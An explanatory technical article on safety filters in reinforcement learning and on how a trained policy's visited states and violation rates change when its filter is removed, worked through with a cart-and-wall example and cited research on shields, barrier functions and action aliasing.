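# State-distribution shift when a safety filter is removed from a trained reinforcement-learning policy

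## Safety filters and what a test without the filter measures

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It passes most commands through unchanged and replaces those that would lead to an accident. Aerospace engineers, who often call the idea run time assurance, developed it over several decades. Since about 2018, researchers have also applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a behaviour by trial and error. The filter allows the program to learn this way on a machine that must not crash. Because it prevents crashes, and often near-crashes, the program does not experience them during training. If someone later switches the filter off, the program can encounter situations that were not in its training. This change in the situations it encounters is called state-distribution shift.

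### The policy and its environment

The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that takes in the current state of the world and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. The policy is now usually a neural network. Everything outside it is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018), an early paper on filters for learning agents, defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The reward function returns a number at every step. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

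Alshiekh and colleagues give their process a single initial state. Most practical tasks instead draw the first state of each episode at random from a *start distribution*. A state drawn from the task's ordinary start distribution is a *nominal start*. The *visitation distribution* is the share of all steps spent in each state when a policy runs many times from such starts. It depends on the starts, the policy and the transition function, so changing any one of these alone can change it.

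### A cart and a wall

The running example is a cart rolling straight towards a wall. Its state is its distance *d* from the wall in metres and its closing speed *v* in metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². The only rule is that it must not hit the wall.

A body that brakes at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* travels v²/(2b) before it stops. With b = 2 that is v²/4, so the cart can avoid the wall exactly when

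d ≥ v²/4.

At 1 m/s it needs 0.25 m, and at 2 m/s it needs 1 m. A state that meets the condition is *viable*, meaning that some sequence of allowed actions avoids a violation forever.

If the cart is 0.9 m from the wall and closing at 2 m/s, it has broken no rule, but its state is *irrecoverable* because even under full braking it would hit the wall roughly 0.7 seconds later at about 0.63 m/s. At 1.05 m and the same speed, the cart can still stop if it starts braking hard within about 0.025 seconds. This is a *near-boundary* state, which is viable but leaves few safe actions.

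The cart has two boundaries. The constraint boundary is the wall itself, at d = 0. The edge of the viable set is the curve d = v²/4, which meets the wall only when the cart is standing still. In any state between the two, the cart can no longer avoid hitting the wall, and this region widens with the square of the speed.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, work through the same problem with a braking limit of 1, which gives d ≥ v²/2. They call the states that satisfy every rule now the constraint set, and the largest part of it in which a controller can keep the system forever the viability kernel. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, borrows the term "winning region" from game theory for the viable states and calls a state dangerous if the environment can force a violation from it,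 whatever the agent does. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats the gap between the constraint set and the viability kernel as the basic problem of safety-critical control, because an action can look harmless now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

The gap also affects how to interpret a failure, because a collision log records the moment of contact. The decision that made contact unavoidable came earlier, when no rule had yet been broken.

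### One step through the filter

In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a filter as three components: a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposed action when the check fails. Suppose the cart is 1.15 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and a new decision is due every 0.1 seconds.

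1. The policy reads the state and returns a *proposed action*, here to coast without braking.
2. The monitor works out where coasting leads. After a tenth of a second the cart would be at 0.95 m, still at 2 m/s, and would need 1 m to stop. The check fails.
3. The filter substitutes another action, say full braking. This is the *executed action*, and the step counts as an *intervention*.
4. The environment receives only the executed action. The cart arrives at 0.96 m doing 1.8 m/s, a speed from which it needs 0.81 m, and the next step begins.

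If the cart had been at 1.5 m, coasting would have left it at 1.3 m with room to spare, and the filter would have passed the proposed action unchanged.

The filter is a function φ that maps a state *s* and a proposed action *a* to the executed action φ(s, a). For a safe proposal, φ(s, a) = a. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls a filter perfect if it intervenes exactly when the proposal would take the system out of the largest safe set. For the cart, that set is d ≥ v²/4. Few real systems have such a simple boundary, so practical filters approximate it, and a cautious approximation intervenes earlier than necessary.

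### The main kinds of filter

Safety filters differ in how they identify unsafe actions and how they handle them. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups the ways of handling them into three types: replacing the unsafe action with a safe one, projecting it onto the nearest safe one, and masking unsafe actions so that the policy can choose only among the rest.

Masking is common where states and actions are finite in number, and filters in that setting are usually called *shields*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how to compute one. The algorithm starts with the states that violate the rule and adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set, whatever the agent does. It repeats this until the set stops growing. The shield then forbids any action that could lead into the finished set. At 1.15 m and 2 m/s, a masked policy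 could not choose to coast, so there would be no unsafe proposal to replace and no intervention to count. A shield can also act after the policy and overwrite its choice, as in the four steps above.

Projection is the usual method for continuous actions such as braking force. It uses a *control barrier function*, a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the moving cart, h = d − v²/4 works. At every step, the filter selects the action closest to the proposed one that does not let *h* fall too fast. One version of this condition requires the next value of *h* to be at least a fixed fraction of the present value. At 1.15 m and 2 m/s, *h* is 0.15. If the fraction is one half, the mildest braking that satisfies the condition is about 1.2 m/s², gentler than the full 2 m/s². Wang and colleagues see this smoothness as the advantage over an abrupt switch, which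 can make a machine chatter when its controller keeps driving it towards the boundary.

A *predictive* filter runs a model of the system forward, or solves a trajectory-planning problem, before it allows an action. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) presents such filters as a way to bring potentially unsafe learned controllers, and human operators, into safety-critical systems.

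The last kind switches to a *backup policy*. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a policy that holds the system inside a small region already known to be safe, and can steer it back there from the surrounding states within a set time without violating a constraint on the way. For the cart, braking fully until stopped qualifies. The paper also reviews model predictive shielding, which is both predictive and switching. This method simulates the proposed action for one control interval and the backup policy from then on. If the whole simulated path obeys the constraint and ends in the safe region, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise, it switches to the backup policy at once.

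Kim and colleagues point out that this design can reject a proposal even when the main policy would have stayed safe by itself, because the filter checks whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed. A backup policy that acts too gently makes this worse. Suppose the cart's backup brakes at only 1 m/s². It then needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, so the filter steps in at around that distance. The cart could be saved anywhere down to 1 m, but training will not include distances between 1 m and 2 m at that speed. The states that a filter withholds from training therefore depend on the filter's design as well as on the physics.

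### Why anyone takes the filter away

Some of the reasons are practical. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a humanoid robot with a filter in simulation, then deploy the policy without one. They note that projection methods typically solve an optimisation problem at every control step, which is difficult on a humanoid with tight deadlines and limited onboard computing power. They also cite poor state estimates. Sensors are noisy, and a filter can only check the state it receives. If the cart's range sensor reads 10 cm too long, a cart at 0.95 m and 2 m/s appears to be at 1.05 m, and the monitor wrongly classifies its state as viable. A reading that is 10 cm too short can make the filter brake unnecessarily.

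Hobbs and colleagues point out that a filter also makes a system more expensive and complex, requires more evidence for certification, and adds components that can fail and openings for an attacker. They think a filter should not be used where a simple controller would do or where the main controller can be exhaustively verified.

Another reason to test without the filter is to find out what the training produced. Yang and colleagues observe that a policy which always runs behind a filter may never internalise the constraint. When such a policy avoids a wall, it may have braked in time itself or the filter may have braked for it, and the only direct way to tell is to remove the filter.

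Many designs never remove the filter. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying the safety specification during both learning and execution, so their shield stays in place. Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the most permissive filter available, and support this with a theorem about the return such a policy can reach. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive games, deploys each policy with the filter it trained with and calls this critical to the framework, because the policy has learned to cooperate with that filter. *FAITH* (2026) uses a task reward with no safety term and evaluates the task policy and the filter together.

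For systems like these, a bad result without the filter does not necessarily mean the design is defective. *FAITH*'s task objective does not reward the policy itself for being safe, and it would be odd to fault the policy for not doing a job that the designers assigned to another module.

The objection depends on the filter always being there, and the best-documented filter in service suggests some caution about assuming that. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when its predicted path meets the terrain. In May 2016 it recovered a jet whose student pilot had passed out in a turn. But the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for it include many situations in which it must not act, such as during landing, during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and whenever a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot must also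 be able to turn it off, and one pilot in a study of the system thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The F-16's main controller is a person, but the filter would have the same gaps in coverage if a learned policy were flying. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges another gap: if the model behind a shield wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. The behaviour of the bare policy therefore has some bearing even on a system whose filter nobody intends to remove.

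### Testing with the filter and without it

*Filter-on evaluation* runs the trained policy with the filter active and counts violations, so the count describes the policy and filter together. With a perfect filter, a cart policy that always accelerates towards the wall records no collisions, just like a policy that brakes in good time. The number of interventions would distinguish the two policies, but a low number means only that the policy seldom proposed an unsafe action in the states that the filter let it reach.

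*Filter-off evaluation* runs the same policy with the same weights but sends every proposed action straight to the environment. The violations the policy still commits are its *residual violations*, usually summarized as the share of episodes from a given start distribution that contain at least one. If the filter-on and filter-off tests use the same starts and environment, the difference between their violation rates is the protection the filter provided in episodes that began from those starts.

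Comparing runs with and without the filter isolates the filter's effect only if nothing else changes. During training, a policy usually explores by sampling actions at random around a preferred value. At deployment, Yang and colleagues use the average action instead, which is common practice. Comparing a filtered training run with an unfiltered deployment run would therefore mix the effect of the filter with that of the exploration noise, so both evaluations need the same noise setting.

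Even a clean comparison does not show why the residual violations happen, and the visitation distribution is relevant to that question. *Covariate shift* occurs when the inputs to a fixed rule come from one distribution while the rule is being fitted and from another when it is in use. A policy trained behind a filter faces this shift when the filter is removed. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows in its equations that, with a filter in the loop, the average that drives each policy update runs over states sampled under the *filtered* policy. Without the filter, the policy's own actions determine which states come next. A cart that trained behind a perfect filter, from viable starts, has never been at 0.9 m and 2 m/s, but it can reach that state in a filter-off run.

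The test result also depends on the start distribution. Oh and colleagues assume that every training episode begins in the safe set. In their navigation task, Yang and colleagues randomise the start, the obstacles and the goal, but ensure that the agent begins in a safe state. Both choices are sensible for training, but a collision rate measured in a test applies only to the start distribution used. A cart released at 5 m and 1 m/s has twenty times the distance it needs to stop, so a thousand clean runs from there are little evidence about the same policy at 1.05 m and 2 m/s unless some of those runs pass close to that state.

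## What a filtered policy sees and fails to learn

A policy trained behind a safety filter may never reach states close to a violation. Or it may reach them often but never learn what its own proposed actions would do there, because the filter replaces them. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, describe both effects in the training of robot teams, where the filter keeps near-collision states out of the data and hides the consequences of unsafe actions. Different design choices make each problem worse.

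### Missing states

When the cart's backup policy brakes at only 1 m/s², the filter intervenes about 2 m from the wall if the cart is moving at 2 m/s. Suppose the learned policy starts braking at the same point and at the same rate. It is then safe in every state it met in training. If the cart were instead moving at 2 m/s only 1.2 m from the wall, hard braking would still stop it in time, but braking at 1 m/s² would let it hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s. Training could not correct this because it never included such a state.

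The tuning of a filter can have the same effect as a weak backup. In the control barrier function filter, this depends on the fraction of the safety margin *h* that each step must preserve. At a fraction of 0.5, the filter starts slowing a cart coasting at 2 m/s when it is 1.4 m from the wall. At 0.9, it starts at 3 m, three times the cart's stopping distance. If 2 m/s is the cart's top speed, the cart will never be 1.2 m from the wall at that speed unless an episode starts there.

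Training often rules out such starts too. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained quadrotor policies with a predictive filter and also used the filter to choose where episodes begin. Many tasks prescribe no starting state, so a simulator may draw one from anywhere in the constraint set, including irrecoverable states. With a *safe reset*, the simulator redraws the starting state until the filter can find a safe trajectory from it. Safe resets made learning much faster and raised the final return.

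For the cart, a safe reset would discard the irrecoverable state of 0.9 m and 2 m/s, but also any viable state that the filter fails to certify. In the main simulations of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the filter planned 0.4 seconds ahead (20 steps at 50 steps per second). A cart filter with that horizon, and with standing still as its only safe endpoint, would reject every start faster than 0.8 m/s, however far away the wall was.

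Restricted starts can also distort comparisons between methods. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate published comparisons using the original code. They found cases in which only the safe-learning agents had the easier starts, while the ordinary agents had to learn from a wider range that included unrecoverable conditions such as crashes. Some studies had also tuned only their own method. When Hamilton and colleagues accounted for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

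### Missing consequences

A perfect filter lets the cart come much closer. A policy with a reward for speed may often reach 1.05 m at 2 m/s. If it proposes to coast there, the filter brakes, the cart stays off the wall, and the policy receives the same reward as if it had chosen to brake. After ten thousand such visits, the data contain many near-boundary states but no example of what happens when the cart coasts from them. Longer training adds more visits but still no examples of coasting.

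A perfect filter keeps the policy out of only those states outside the viable set, where no action can prevent a violation. The policy loses little by not practising there, but it doesn't learn that these states are bad. In ordinary reinforcement learning, collisions give them a low value, and repeated updates propagate that value back to states near the boundary and the actions that led from there out of the viable set. With the filter in place, there are no collisions to start this process.

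Masking leads to the same gap in a different way. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a masked policy as one that gives unsafe actions zero probability and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the usual kind of policy network, the raw score for coasting at 1.15 m and 2 m/s then has no effect on the action probabilities, so training does not lower it. Methods that learn a value for each action have a similar problem because they choose and compare only permitted actions, so the network can only extrapolate the value of coasting in that state from other states and actions.

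### What the optimality theorem covers

The strongest theoretical result in favour of training behind a filter is the theorem of Oh and colleagues. They treat the filter φ as part of the environment. In this *filtered* decision process, a proposal *a* in state *s* has the effect and the reward of the executed action:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the largest safe set, that transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect, unchanging filter exists. (There are also some technical conditions on the state and action spaces.) Three conclusions follow:

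1. Whatever policies the learning algorithm tries, the system never leaves the safe set during training.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this type also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, then that policy, *run through the same filter*, comes within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve in the original process.

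In experiments with a simulated car, policies trained behind a filter matched or exceeded the returns of unfiltered baselines. Training produced no violations with a filter that simulated each proposed action ahead of time, but some with a filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety. *Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theory to two-player competitive games, where an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies as long as both players keep their filters.

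All of this concerns the policy and the filter together. To see why it gives no assurance about the policy alone, consider the value of a proposal in the filtered process:

Q(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)], with s′ drawn from P(· | s, φ(s, a)).

Here γ discounts future rewards and V is the value of the next state. The proposal *a* appears only inside φ, so two proposals that lead to the same executed action have the same value.

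Two carts start 1.15 m from a wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s. One cart's policy always proposes coasting. The other's proposes whatever the filter would execute in response to coasting, which at this distance is mostly full braking. With the filter on, both carts follow the same path and earn the same reward, so if one policy is optimal, the other is too. With the filter off, the braking policy still keeps its cart from hitting the wall, but the coasting cart hits it at 2 m/s in under 0.6 seconds.

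By the same construction, for any task, every optimal policy that relies on the filter has an equally good counterpart that proposes the filter's corrections itself. Under the theorem, a filtered policy can therefore be safe without its filter, but being optimal does not guarantee that it is. The learning algorithm determines which kind of policy training produces.

### Action aliasing

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this many-to-one mapping *action aliasing* and work out its effect on learning. Many methods for continuous actions train two networks: an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the return. For a policy π with parameters θ that returns a single action in each state, the actor's update follows the gradient

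∇_θ J = E[∇_θ π(s) ∇_a Q(s, a)], evaluated at a = π(s).

The last factor is the slope of the critic's estimate, which is how much the estimated value changes when the action changes slightly. At 1.15 m and 2 m/s, the barrier filter with its fraction at one half replaces any proposed braking gentler than about 1.2 m/s² with 1.2 m/s². An accurate critic therefore gives all of those proposals the same value, and the slope is zero. A policy that proposes no braking gets no gradient towards braking harder.

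When an action has several components, projection moves an unsafe proposal perpendicularly onto the boundary of the safe set. All proposals along that perpendicular line become the same executed action, and at a corner, so do all proposals within a wedge. The gradient disappears in the perpendicular direction but remains along the boundary. A policy can then improve by shifting its proposals parallel to the boundary without bringing them any closer to it.

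Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a single state of a quadrotor-balancing task. They trained a critic on random actions and then updated a policy for 50 steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which happened to be safe. With the filter in the environment, the policy settled on an unsafe proposal, and projecting that proposal did not give the best action either. When they instead built the projection into the policy and differentiated through it, the policy again failed to reach the best action, because the projection's derivative is zero in the perpendicular direction.

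The problem can be milder in practice, because critics are never exact and may smooth over the flat region, leaving some slope there. In full training runs, training with the filter in the environment converged reliably, while differentiating through the filter led to several failed runs. But a slope caused by approximation error may not point towards safety. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so that proposals further outside the safe set get lower scores.

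Random exploration can make a policy prefer unsafe proposals instead of being indifferent to them. Suppose the cart's reward favours speed, so that 1.2 m/s² is the best executed action in this state, and the policy explores by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If the policy centres its proposals on 1.2, half of them brake harder than necessary and lose some reward. If it centres them on 0.2, only about 2% do, because the filter raises nearly all the others to exactly 1.2. As long as the noise persists, the policy earns more reward by centring its proposals well outside the safe set. With both the filter and the noise removed, it would brake at 0.2 m/s², and the cart would need 10 m to stop.

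### Which action the learner stores

Whenever the filter intervenes, the learning algorithm could save either the action the policy proposed or the one the filter used instead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes four options. The table shows them for the earlier step in which the policy proposed to coast and the filter braked fully. All four save the same next state.

| Option | Action stored | Reward stored |
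|---|---|---|
| Naive | Coast | As received |
| Adaption penalty | Coast | As received, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Full braking | As received |
| Both | Two records, one for each action | Penalty on the coasting record only |

*On-policy* algorithms learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the data saved for one of the most common, proximal policy optimization (PPO), include the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to its action. The update uses this value to make the action more or less probable. This calculation does not work for the executed action when the filter has chosen it instead of the policy, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that on-policy methods must store the proposed action. The cart's data then show coasting slowing it from 2 to 1.8 m/s, which is true of the filtered system but not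 of the cart itself. If the outcome was better than expected, the update makes coasting more likely.

*Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they can store the executed action and treat the filter as an expert. They then record that full braking slowed the cart, which is true with or without the filter. However, they no longer record coasting in that state, so the critic can only extrapolate its value. If the actor searches for the action with the highest estimate, it may settle on coasting because the critic has overrated it. Avoiding this error takes both accurate records and a learning rule that keeps the policy close to them. For example, an algorithm that trains its policy to copy the stored actions would learn to brake.

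The filter also affects which executed actions the learner observes. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, projection concentrates these actions on the edge of the safe set, and a fixed backup policy makes its own action unusually common. A filter that picks a random safe replacement spreads out the executed actions.

The same survey tested the storage options on a simulated quadrotor with five learning algorithms, each trained ten times. Storing the executed action seemed to help only under projection, and it reduced performance when the filter replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. These scores measure the policy and filter together, so the best-scoring option may not produce the safest proposals. *FAITH* trains the task policy on-policy through the filter, but trains the safety modules from a store that keeps older unsafe and near-boundary transitions.

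### An experiment with robot teams

Gadipudi and colleagues compared two learning algorithms that handle proposals differently. In their simulation, three robots had to cross an area with four obstacles. Each robot controlled its own acceleration and sensed only its surroundings. A central filter corrected the whole team's actions during training.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains the actor to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. When the researchers removed the filter, all the robots reached their goals, but 98.3% of episodes contained a collision. The policy had learned to reach the goals but not to avoid collisions. In implicit Q-learning (IQL), the critic evaluates only executed actions from the stored data. The policy learns to imitate those actions, with more weight on the ones that turned out well and on steps where the filter intervened. Using IQL reduced the collision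 rate to 8.0%.

The gap suggests that most of SAC's collisions happened because it had not seen the consequences of unsafe actions during training, as the researchers argue from action aliasing. But the gap does not isolate the effect of aliasing, because the two algorithms differ in other ways and each collected its own training data.

The researchers then ran the same policies, without further training, on teams of sixteen robots with two obstacles. Both algorithms had collisions in every episode. The researchers attribute this to states missing from training, since three robots never produce the crowded near-collisions that sixteen do. That is plausible, but the result alone is weak evidence for it, because sixteen robots form 120 pairs and three form only 3. If all of IQL's collisions had been between robots, and every pair had kept the same independent risk, the additional pairs alone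 would have raised an 8% collision rate for three robots to about 96% for sixteen. In another part of the study, extra training on artificial near-collision states prevented most of the collisions in the larger teams, which is better evidence for the researchers' explanation.

### Measured differences in the states visited

Counting the steps that violate a constraint is a simple way to see how a filter changes the training data. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had a simulated quadrotor follow a figure-eight path whose ends lay slightly outside the permitted area. Without a filter or any penalty, 82.8% of training steps violated a constraint. The best-performing penalty on violations reduced this to 67.0%. With the filter, safe resets and a penalty on corrections, it was 0.22%. The researchers attribute the remaining violations to having softened the constraints so that the filter could always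 find a solution.

The filter seems to account for most of this difference, since changing the weight of the correction penalty from 0.1 to 100 left the rate at 0.22% or 0.23%. The filtered policies therefore encountered almost no states beyond the constraint boundary. But the rate doesn't measure how much time they spent just inside the boundary, so a policy that stayed well away and one that the filter kept stopping at the edge could have the same rate.

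*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) maps the states that policies visit while balancing a pendulum, a pole on a cart, or a quadrotor. The policies also choose how long to wait before the next decision. A run time assurance layer predicts the next state and switches to a conventional balancing controller if the predicted tilt is too large. In plots of 100 test episodes, policies with this layer stayed in a much more compact region than those without it. A measure of sideways displacement, accumulated over the episode, was 2.95 with the layer and 5.81 without it for the cart and pole, and 2.33 and 6.99 for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane.

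The displacement numbers are more reliable than some of the plots. For the pendulum, the axes are angle and angular speed. The plots for the other two systems use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two without preserving distances, so the area of a cloud of points does not show how far the system strayed.

More importantly, for the version without the layer, Haroon and colleagues trained separate policies with both the override and the penalty for triggering it disabled. They did not switch off the filter on a trained policy. The comparison therefore shows how two kinds of training led policies to visit different states, and it cannot separate the effect of the override from that of the penalty.

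Overrides during the test explain little of the difference, because the layer overrode only 0.04% of decisions for the cart and pole and 1.96% for the planar quadrotor. In another experiment, with a quadrotor that could move in all three dimensions, the layer never intervened during the test, so switching it off would not have changed the states the policy visited. The policy still tilted sideways about half as much as one trained without the layer, with scores of 0.044 and 0.085 on a similar accumulated measure.

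## How the shift unfolds after the filter is removed

If the start state and all random events are the same, a trained policy behaves identically with the filter on or off until it proposes an action that the filter would have changed. The share of filtered episodes that contain an intervention therefore limits how much can change when the filter is removed.

### Two runs with the same random numbers

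Suppose the trained cart policy is run twice from the same start, once with the filter and once without it, using the same random numbers at each step to sample the policy's action and any disturbance in the environment. The two runs are identical until the filter first intervenes. At each step before then, the policy receives the same state in both runs and proposes the same action, the filter passes it, and both carts reach the same next state. At the first intervention, the filtered cart executes the corrected action while the unfiltered cart executes the proposed one, so their states can differ from the next step onward.

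Mathematicians call this shared randomness a *coupling*. Let T be the step of the first intervention in the filtered run. The states of the two runs at step t can differ only if T came earlier, so

P(s_t^on ≠ s_t^off) ≤ P(T < t).

The *total-variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of states. One run can be inside a given set while the other is outside it only if their states differ. The distance between the two state distributions at step t therefore has the same limit:

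TV(d_t^on, d_t^off) ≤ P(T < t).

If the filter intervenes before step 50 in 3% of episodes, removing it changes the probability that the cart is within 1 m of the wall at step 50 by at most three percentage points.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a training algorithm that limits how far each update changes a policy, uses the same argument to compare the policy before and after an update. If the two versions choose different actions with probability at most α in every state, the chance that they have disagreed before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t. When α is 1%, this bound is about 63% after 100 steps. Similarly, a filter that rarely intervenes at any one step can still alter most long episodes.

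### From interventions to violations

Suppose the filter prevents every violation. A filtered episode without an intervention is then safe, and so is its filter-off twin, because the two are identical. Only episodes with an intervention can turn into violations:

filter-off violation rate ≤ share of filter-on episodes with at least one intervention.

If the filter intervenes in 2% of episodes, at most 2% of episodes run without it from the same starting states can contain a violation. This is true no matter how little the policy has learned about walls, because the filter may rarely intervene either when the policy seldom reaches dangerous states or when it handles them properly.

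If the filter intervenes in 90% of episodes, the bound allows any violation rate up to 90%, and the actual rate depends on the filter. With a perfect filter, the first missing correction leaves the cart unable to recover, so it hits the wall in each of these episodes unless time runs out first, and the violation rate is close to 90%. A cautious filter can intervene just as often without preventing any violations. The barrier filter that preserves 0.9 of the safety margin at each step starts to slow a cart coasting at 2 m/s when it is 3 m from the wall. A policy that waits until 1.5 m to brake fully triggers this filter on every approach, but without the filter it stops half a metre short of the wall.

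The bound depends on the share of *episodes* with an intervention, but researchers often report the share of decisions. Haroon and colleagues report overrides in 0.04% of decisions for the cart and pole and 1.96% for the planar quadrotor. If an episode had 500 decisions, the cart and pole would average 0.2 overrides per episode, so up to 20% of episodes could contain at least one. The quadrotor would average about ten, so every episode could contain one and the bound would rule out nothing.

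Several common departures from the set-up break the bound:

- **An imperfect filter.** Some filtered episodes then contain violations without any intervention. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove a version that covers this case: the filter-off violation probability is at most the filter-on violation probability plus the probability of an intervention. With 1% and 2%, the limit is 3%.
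- **Different starts.** The 2% may come entirely from the 2% of starts that place the cart closest to the wall. In a test that uses only those starts, the filter would intervene in every episode.
- **A different rule for choosing actions.** A policy that samples its actions might pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, and never need a correction. Its average action drives straight into the obstacle. If the filter-off test uses average actions, the intervention count must use them too.

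The count must also come from the finished policy, because totals logged during training come from earlier versions of it. For a masked policy, the relevant number is how often it would have chosen a forbidden action without the mask.

### Where the extra cost arises

The coupling limits how often the two runs part but not what happens afterwards. For that, there is an exact formula, the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies. Let a violation cost 1, and let J be the expected total cost of an episode, with later costs discounted by γ. Let Q_on(s, a) be the expected cost if the environment receives action *a* in state *s* and the filter is active from the next step on. Applied to the same policy with and without its filter φ, the lemma becomes

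J_off − J_on = E_off[ Σ_t γ^t ( Q_on(s_t, a_t) − Q_on(s_t, φ(s_t, a_t)) ) ].

Here a_t is the action the policy proposes, and E_off is the average over runs with the filter off. Each term in the sum is the effect of one missing correction, and it is zero whenever the filter would have left the proposed action unchanged.

We can see why the formula holds by starting with an episode that has the filter on throughout, then switching it off for the first step, then for the first two steps, and so on until it is off for the whole episode. Each change adds one term to the formula.

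The average is over the states the unfiltered policy visits, but training sampled the states the filtered policy visits. Kakade and Langford describe a similar "measure mismatch" between the states a policy visits during learning and those an optimal policy would visit. Their bound on the resulting loss includes the largest ratio between the two visitation distributions. That ratio is infinite if the optimal policy visits a state the learning policy never visits, so a small average error on the training states does not guarantee a small loss.

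The cart example shows how the penalty can arise in either familiar or unfamiliar states. Suppose the policy always proposes to coast. A perfect filter first corrects it at, say, 1.15 m and 2 m/s. Without the filter, the cart coasts to 0.95 m, where even the filter could no longer prevent a collision. Ignoring discounting, the term for this one step accounts for the whole collision penalty. Training included the state at 1.15 m but not the effect of coasting there, because the filter always intervened.

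The cautious barrier filter would make its first correction at 2.9 m. If that correction is missing, the cart can still be stopped from 2.7 m, and it can still be stopped after each of the next eight missing corrections. Without the tenth, at 1.1 m, the cart reaches 0.9 m, which is too close because full braking prevents a crash only from 1 m or farther. The filter would have slowed the cart to about 1.4 m/s by 1.1 m, but without it the cart is still moving at 2 m/s. The cart's states drift a little further from the training data at every step, so the drift is largest at the last step where braking can prevent a crash. The outcome therefore depends on how the network extrapolates to speeds that were absent from its training data so close to the wall.

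### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Imitation learning has the same structure, because a policy learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations and then has to act alone. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the policy's errors compound, so its extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result for a task with T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. If the policy disagrees with the expert with average probability ε in the states the *expert* visits, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

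One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen. The other appears because a mistake can put the policy in states that the demonstrations never covered, where it may incur the maximum loss on every remaining step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step.

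For a safety filter, the filtered policy corresponds to the expert, the bare policy to the learner, and an intervention to a disagreement between them. The analogy holds in that ε is measured on states visited under supervision, while the penalties come from states the learner reaches alone. If a violation counts only once per episode, later steps add nothing and the bound falls to Tε. This is a looser form of the coupling bound, because the share of episodes with an intervention cannot exceed the average number of interventions per episode. The bound remains quadratic in T for penalties that accumulate, such as time spent outside a permitted lane.

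Ross and colleagues also prove a limit of uTε, where ε is now measured on the states that the learner visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. It is small if the expert can recover within a few steps. For the cart behind the cautious filter, one coasting step at 2.9 m adds nothing to the cost, but at 1.1 m it causes a collision that no expert could prevent.

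The analogy with imitation learning is weaker in how errors arise. Imitation training directly reduces ε because it penalises every departure from the expert. Training behind a filter may not penalise the policy for disagreeing with the filter, because of action aliasing. These disagreements can then be frequent and systematic, which makes the T²ε bound too large to be informative.

When actions are continuous, an imitator almost never reproduces an action such as a braking force exactly, so researchers measure how far off it is. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that any regression problem meeting certain regularity conditions can be embedded in an imitation task in which errors compound. Comparing runs with and without the filter avoids this difficulty, because both runs execute exactly the same action whenever the filter passes a proposal, so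 there is no small error to compound.

### Training the policy to avoid interventions

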